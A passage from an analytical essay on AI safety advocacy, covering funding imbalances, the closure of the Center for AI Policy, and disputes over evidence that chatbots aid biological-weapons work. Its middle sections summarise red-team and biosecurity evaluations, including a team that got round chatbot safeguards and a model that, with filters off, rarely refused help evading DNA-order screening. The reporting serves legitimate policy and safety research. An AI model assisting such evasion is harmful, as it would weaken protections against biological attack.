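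It is less clear that this balance between research and advocacy is a problem. Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can help a thousand carpenters, but a site with five surveyors and one carpenter will produce very few houses. He thought the field had already done most of the basic research it needed and had many good proposals that nobody was promoting. The comparison holds only if those proposals are ready. The center's own bill took ten months to appear and drew objections to its technical definitions, which suggests that some research was still needed, at least in 2023. His argument is stronger for 2025, and strongest against abstract research that never leads to a proposal.

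Williams estimated that less than 3% of AI safety money went to advocacy. He looked through publicly listed grants and found that under 2% went to 501(c)(4)-style work. He then allowed for unpublished grants and individual donors, and was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million of a possible $800 million a year. Williams's 3% figure is much less certain than it sounds, because his range runs from $8 million to $120 million if the total is $800 million.

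The 3% and the three-to-one ratio measure different imbalances. The 3% is a share of all AI safety spending, including technical research, while the ratio covers only governance, where advocates were about 22% of the people Green-Lowe counted. At the center's cost of roughly $160,000 per employee, every researcher and advocate on his list would together cost about $41 million a year, or 5% of $800 million, so most of the other 97% was probably never going to be spent on policy of any kind.

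Later writers have continued the dispute. *If you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* finds that only three of the 158 grants made in 2025 by Coefficient Giving's fund for work on transformative AI were for policy, and that none of the three went to a group that can lobby substantially. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* used the 3.6-to-one ratio in 2026, when it was about a year old. It adds that funders treat repetition as redundancy, although most people become convinced by hearing the same message many times. If that is right, asking what a second or third group would add is a better way to judge research than advocacy.

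Green-Lowe blamed the imbalance partly on who makes the grants. He estimated from public biographies of staff at five large funders that people with research backgrounds outnumbered political experts by almost four to one. The exact ratio means little because he counted people with some political experience as fractions of an expert, but he found only one person who clearly qualified as a full expert. He also wanted funders to publish scoring systems, like those he had used when managing grant competitions for homelessness services. He wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have turned the job down and saved them the money.

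Funders replied that AI policy is hard to score. One grantmaker doubted that any functioning fund used formal criteria, and Green-Lowe answered with several examples. Another feared that an organisation judged on its number of meetings would fill its calendar with unimportant ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well. The center's 406 meetings would have done well on a simple count, but scoring their quality would have required the political judgement that he thought funders lacked. Hiring people with that judgement therefore seems more urgent than writing the scoring system.

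### Groups that survived

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also started in 2023 and received one of Coefficient's three policy grants in 2025. It mainly does research and operates under the legal umbrella of a charity, so it could take money that the center could not. Green-Lowe associated it with moderate requests, such as more funding for the federal standards agency. Its survival fits the complaint that funders preferred research, but its work was different from the center's.

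Americans for Responsible Innovation is a closer match, since it is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress. Open Philanthropy gave it $3 million in August 2024, nearly twice the center's annual budget, so an advocacy group could meet the high bar. Williams said the group had the biggest team on the issue, substantial policymaking experience and its own researchers. It also worked on AI's present harms and asked for less drastic laws than the center did. Its experience or its moderation might explain the grant.

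The AI Policy Network helps to separate the two. It has lobbied Congress since early 2024. Mark Beall, who leads its lobbying and previously spent more than ten years at the Defense Department, has warned about superintelligence and loss of control on Fox News and before a House committee. The network was still looking for money when the center closed, but a forum commenter later believed it had enough for most of 2026. An advocacy group could evidently speak frankly about catastrophe and still get funding, at least when the person speaking already had standing in Washington.

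The Secure AI Project worked on state bills instead, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, both of which became law in 2025. The center had concentrated on Congress because federal law can override state law and is seldom repealed. That reasoning was sound, but it meant that a small, new team was working in the legislature where success was least likely.

These comparisons support the view that experience mattered more than founding date. They can't establish it, since all four groups are known partly because they lasted, and others that hired experienced people may have closed without anyone writing about them.

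### How much one failure can show

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that hurried hiring raises an advocacy group's risk of closing within two years from 30% to 50%, and a 50% chance that it makes no difference. If one group that hired hurriedly closes within two years, their confidence that haste matters should rise from 50% to about 63%. These rates are invented, but they give a fair idea of how weak the evidence from a single closure is.

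The details of the case are better evidence about hurried hiring than the closure itself. Hurried hiring would be likely to cause mismatched employees, a restructuring and founder departures, and Open Philanthropy's doubts about the center's political skill are consistent with those problems. But the doubts might equally stem from the founders' inexperience, and a less demanding funder might have supported the better team of 2025. Most plausibly, early staffing mistakes made the center a marginal candidate for funding, and it then closed because money for advocacy was scarce.

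The center closed at a bad time, a year before the political opening of 2026. The three main proposals now in Congress share a key part of its bill, a regulator that could block dangerous models. This doesn't prove that the center influenced them, because licensing was a common idea in 2023. But people who had spent two years drafting such a bill and discussing it with staffers would probably have been useful. Keeping the center open from June 2025 to December 2026 would have cost about $2.4 million at its existing size.

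Donors may soon face the same choice on a larger scale. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to find only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington. He fears that they will either push those groups beyond what they can handle, inviting a backlash, or give nothing. The center's experience in 2024 suggests that far less money than these donors will have can overextend an organisation. A donor could reduce that danger by funding fewer people for longer. At the center's costs, $2.9 million would have paid six people for three years, or ten people for less than two.

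## Whether haste cost credibility and created opponents

The Center for AI Policy's closure mainly hurt its own staff and donors. Premise 5 of the closing-window argument also has to cover harm to everyone else. If hurried advocates led officials to distrust any warning about AI, or made enemies who fought every later bill, they hurt careful groups too.

Critics of the 2023 campaigns said that the policy work relied on weak evidence, that the warnings came too early for people to keep believing them, and that the first proposals led opponents to organise. Even if a criticism is true, it counts against haste only if going more slowly would have avoided the harm.

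### The evidence on biological weapons

The best-documented dispute about evidence is over the claim that language models would help people make biological weapons. This danger was easy to explain to politicians, and it supported proposals to stop companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and remove its safeguards.

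In autumn 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, followed up every citation on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI paper about AI models. In the resulting report, *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn considered whether each source showed that a model tells people anything they could not easily find online or in a textbook, and whether missing information is what stops them from doing harm. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

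Only one of the cited papers was an experiment on the subject. Three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots suggested viruses and ways to get them. No group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots had made any difference. Other policy papers cited it anyway, including one from the Center for AI Safety. Much of the remaining support came from Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours but published only its conclusions. A second experiment, released while 1a3orn was writing, also had no comparison group.

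Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations involved, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that employed two of the first experiment's authors. 1a3orn thought Open Philanthropy had either funded badly designed studies by accident or paid for citations to support a ban it already wanted. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that a number of AI researchers shared the post.

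People in the field accepted much of this criticism. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an author of the second experiment acknowledged that some of the criticism was justified, and a co-author of the policy paper called the objections to its biology sources valid. Others pointed to a footnote in the policy paper saying that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to that distinction, but replied that the paper made factual claims about the indefinite future and policy recommendations for the present.

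In a different defence, a SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers hold some evidence they cannot publish without helping attackers. That is a real constraint, but it means outsiders cannot check the evidence. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence has to be unusually careful with the evidence they do show.

It is less clear that haste caused the problem. The second experiment does look rushed. A revised version, posted after early criticism, said that extra training on virology papers had not changed the model's behaviour, but described no test that showed this. However, 1a3orn complained more about motives than speed, and Open Philanthropy was not rushing its grants that year.

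### RAND's comparison

Meanwhile, RAND was running an experiment that included the missing comparison. Its preliminary report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), found that AI could produce worrying text but left its practical effect to later research. The final report followed in January 2024 under the same main title (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024).

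Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and a different chatbot. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a plan strong on one and hopeless on the other scored poorly.

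Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 of teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (*p* = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Twelve teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. The published figures imply a 95% range for the chatbots' true effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions. An attacker with a downloaded model could have avoided such refusals by removing its safeguards, which was the situation described in the policy papers' warnings. An extra team of people skilled at getting round safeguards wrote the best plan, scoring 5.24, although fewer experts judged it and the team seems to have succeeded mainly by reading academic papers.

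The reassuring side was also accused of overstating its evidence. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack when it had tested only planning.

The RAND study does make 1a3orn's darker explanation less likely, namely that Open Philanthropy was paying for research to support a ban. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring, and RAND's result would hardly have helped the case for a ban. Berger later cited that result, alongside a more alarming one from other researchers, as an example of disagreement among Open Philanthropy's grantees.

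In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the federal standards agency, which was preparing to fund AI safety research. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023). They were criticizing AI safety research in general, and they wanted to improve it rather than reduce it. Still, the letter is fairly direct evidence that the field had lost credibility with legislators whose support advocates needed.

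The claims did not win the restrictions either. In July 2024 the NTIA, the agency whose request for comments had first led Wasil to go to Congress, recommended leaving published weights unrestricted for now and watching for specific dangers. According to FedScoop, the agency thought there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. At the end of that year, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available science did not support the popular concerns.

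### Tests of newer models

Most of the 2023 warnings were about future models, so it would be unfair to judge them only by what chatbots could do that year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that year that there was a substantial risk AI would fill in all the missing steps in making biological weapons within two or three years. By early 2025, according to Berger, Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that their models were approaching the companies' own risk thresholds for helping to design such weapons.

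*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory in summer 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and about half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

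The people with AI did get further, and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Two years after Amodei's testimony, AI was still far from giving beginners the skills of a virologist.

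More recent evidence is less comforting. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks for one task that began with choosing materials using only a computer. They found that only 29 people with AI had used materials and a method that could have worked, although the original results suggested that 56 had chosen correctly. The rest had often gone wrong because the models gave them bad advice. Of the 29, 12 succeeded.

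That 41% success rate suggests that poor laboratory skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed, although the people who spotted the bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger effect.

Language models already helped beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to the models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though it made no clear difference on one long written exercise in virology. The newest models are far more knowledgeable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

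The same report shows how much a model's refusals depend on safeguards. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only about 2% of requests to help evade the checks that companies run on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Nobody could rely on such protections in a model whose weights anyone can download and alter.

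People still dispute how dangerous all this makes the world. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue with other SecureBio scientists that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence, because the simplest way to cause harm needs only basic skills. The risk also may not come mainly from beginners. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked worrying biology work, all by scientists. SecureBio produced much of this newer evidence and employed people who worked on the experiment that 1a3orn criticised, so a sceptic might want others to repeat its tests.

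The 2023 warnings about future models now look much better than the papers that advocates cited for them. That does not excuse the papers, since nobody reading them in 2023 could have learned from them what later evidence would show. Advocates in a hurry could have avoided overstatement by asking for tests while saying openly how little anyone knew. Poor evidence is a good reason to require tests, though a ban needs stronger support. As Mouton and colleagues point out, Biden's executive order made companies test their most advanced systems for this danger and report the results to the government.

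### Warnings that come too early

Some people in the field had also worried in 2023 that the warnings would look foolish by 2028 if dangerous AI was still years away. One researcher described how the public might by then have seen AI's benefits and a number of everyday harms, but nothing close to extinction. The alarm of 2023 would then seem as silly as many people had come to find *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 warning about resources running out.

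The researcher wanted campaigners to prepare for this outcome, not to stop, and accepted that the early push might still prove necessary. The researcher advised them to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it could easily take more than a decade. They were also advised to avoid celebrating, and to plan how to help politicians who had spoken up and might later be embarrassed. Finally, the researcher wanted them to work with people studying AI's present harms, who shared their interest in outside testing, licensing and legal liability, and were quite likely to look right in five years.

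The usual answer was that AI would keep impressing people in the meantime, which the researcher agreed was plausible and a strong objection. One reader expected steady progress to have the opposite effect, because people would enjoy useful systems that seemed harmless and conclude that the campaigners had held back something good.

With about a year to go, most of the 2028 scenario has not come true. AI has advanced at least as impressively as the usual answer predicted, most Americans say they are worried about human survival, and the government that once dismissed such fears now asks to see new models before their release. But a milder version of the scenario happened early. By the end of 2024, Leicht thought advocates who had relied heavily on the threat of engineered diseases had lost credibility when studies found little immediate danger. Two months later, the American vice president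 mocked "hand-wringing" about safety.

The crying-wolf problem arrived within about a year instead of five, then eased within another two as models improved. The damage to credibility was real, but apparently recoverable when the technology moves fast. If AI had stalled in 2024, the damage would probably have lasted much longer. If AI remains useful and nothing terrible happens, people could still decide that the campaigners held back something good.

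Leicht thought most organisations usually hedged with care, but that after short meetings and press coverage people remembered the frightening scenario and forgot the hedges. A rough calculation shows how this could damage an advocate's credibility. Suppose a congressional staffer thinks an advocate has a 50% chance of being right about AI, and that there is no danger if the advocate is wrong. The advocate gives a 10% chance of disaster within three years, and no disaster comes. The staffer's confidence in the advocate should fall only to about 47%. If the staffer remembers the advocate giving an 80% chance, it should fall to about 17%. Advocates could prevent some of this loss by taking an afternoon to write a page with the actual odds and leaving it with the staffer.

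### How early proposals may have made enemies

Leicht points out that a law against future dangers imposes burdens before it brings benefits, which helps to explain who opposes it. Companies see reporting duties and paperwork, founders see another obstacle, and voters who already dislike bureaucracy see one more regulation.

He also blamed advocates' associations with other groups. In Europe, advocates wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and when the whole act seemed about to fail, they ended up defending it alongside a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the political right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier for critics to present the bill as the work of people who wanted to slow AI down for their own benefit. Yet when advocates asked for extensive testing, which the leading companies also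 favoured, other critics called it regulatory capture, meaning that big companies were using the rules to keep out smaller ones.

Leicht thought it would have been better to wait until the dangers were more tangible and opponents would find it harder to turn the issue into a partisan fight. This is the most direct challenge to premise 5, because even a well-drafted bill would cause the harm he describes if its sponsors introduced it too soon.

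Berger was less sure, and in March 2025 he wondered whether safety advocates had made "avoidable oversteps" and whether the field could realistically have been better prepared for a fight. He noted that the original version of California's bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he thought opposition from supporters of open-source AI had been damaging.

In the same comment thread, 1a3orn gave some idea of what those supporters might have accepted, writing that temporary rules, or limits that loosened once tests showed that models of a given size were safe, would be much less worrying. A sponsor could write an expiry date or a rising threshold into a bill in a few minutes. But 1a3orn did not believe the field could credibly promise either, because some campaigners wanted the limits to get tighter. If so, part of the conflict came from a real disagreement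 about policy that more time would not have removed.

### Commercial stakes as the rival explanation

The opposition might have appeared however carefully advocates had behaved. Berger himself thought it hard to say how much of it was inevitable, but he attributed some of it to AI's growing economic and strategic importance and to the absence of any large public harm while safety was in the news. If these economic and strategic stakes explain most of the opposition, any binding rule would eventually have threatened somebody's investment, and the industry's super PAC would have formed even if nobody had written SB 1047.

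Both explanations fit some of the best-known facts. Many critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it after its sponsors had made large concessions. They might have done so because they were protecting their financial interests and disliked any regulation, or because the first draft had brought them together and they then stayed organised.

Timing could help tell the explanations apart. If commercial interests caused the opposition, it should have grown with investment in AI. If particular proposals caused it, opposition should have jumped soon after each one. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, which favours the commercial explanation. But that count includes supporters of regulation and companies that only wanted government contracts. A dated list of when each important opponent first lobbied, donated or spoke out would be much better evidence.

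Commercial stakes explain investors' opposition well, but not the opposition of academics who had little to gain from a veto. Some of the companies with the most money at risk were also sympathetic to testing requirements. Most plausibly, the industry would have spent money on politics anyway, while early proposals and weak papers added independent critics who made its case more respectable. Those critics' opposition was probably more avoidable than the industry's.

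Comparing countries provides only limited evidence that binding rules create opponents. Britain's early commitments to AI safety mostly survived a change of government, whereas the EU passed a binding law and, in Leicht's account, was left with a French government determined to obstruct safety efforts. But France also had AI companies to protect, which could explain its opposition. American states would make a fairer comparison because they regulate the same companies under the same national politics. Leicht's case would be much stronger if states that started with a strict bill later found it harder to pass a mild one than states whose first bill was mild.

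Researchers could test the effect more directly by showing state legislators or their staff a mild AI safety bill, after first showing a random half of them a much stricter one. If seeing the strict bill made people less willing to support the mild one, the experiment would measure how much early overreach can reduce support for later bills. If it made the mild bill look reasonable by comparison, as people who want to move the Overton window hope, some proposals that seemed premature in 2023 may have made later ones easier to pass.
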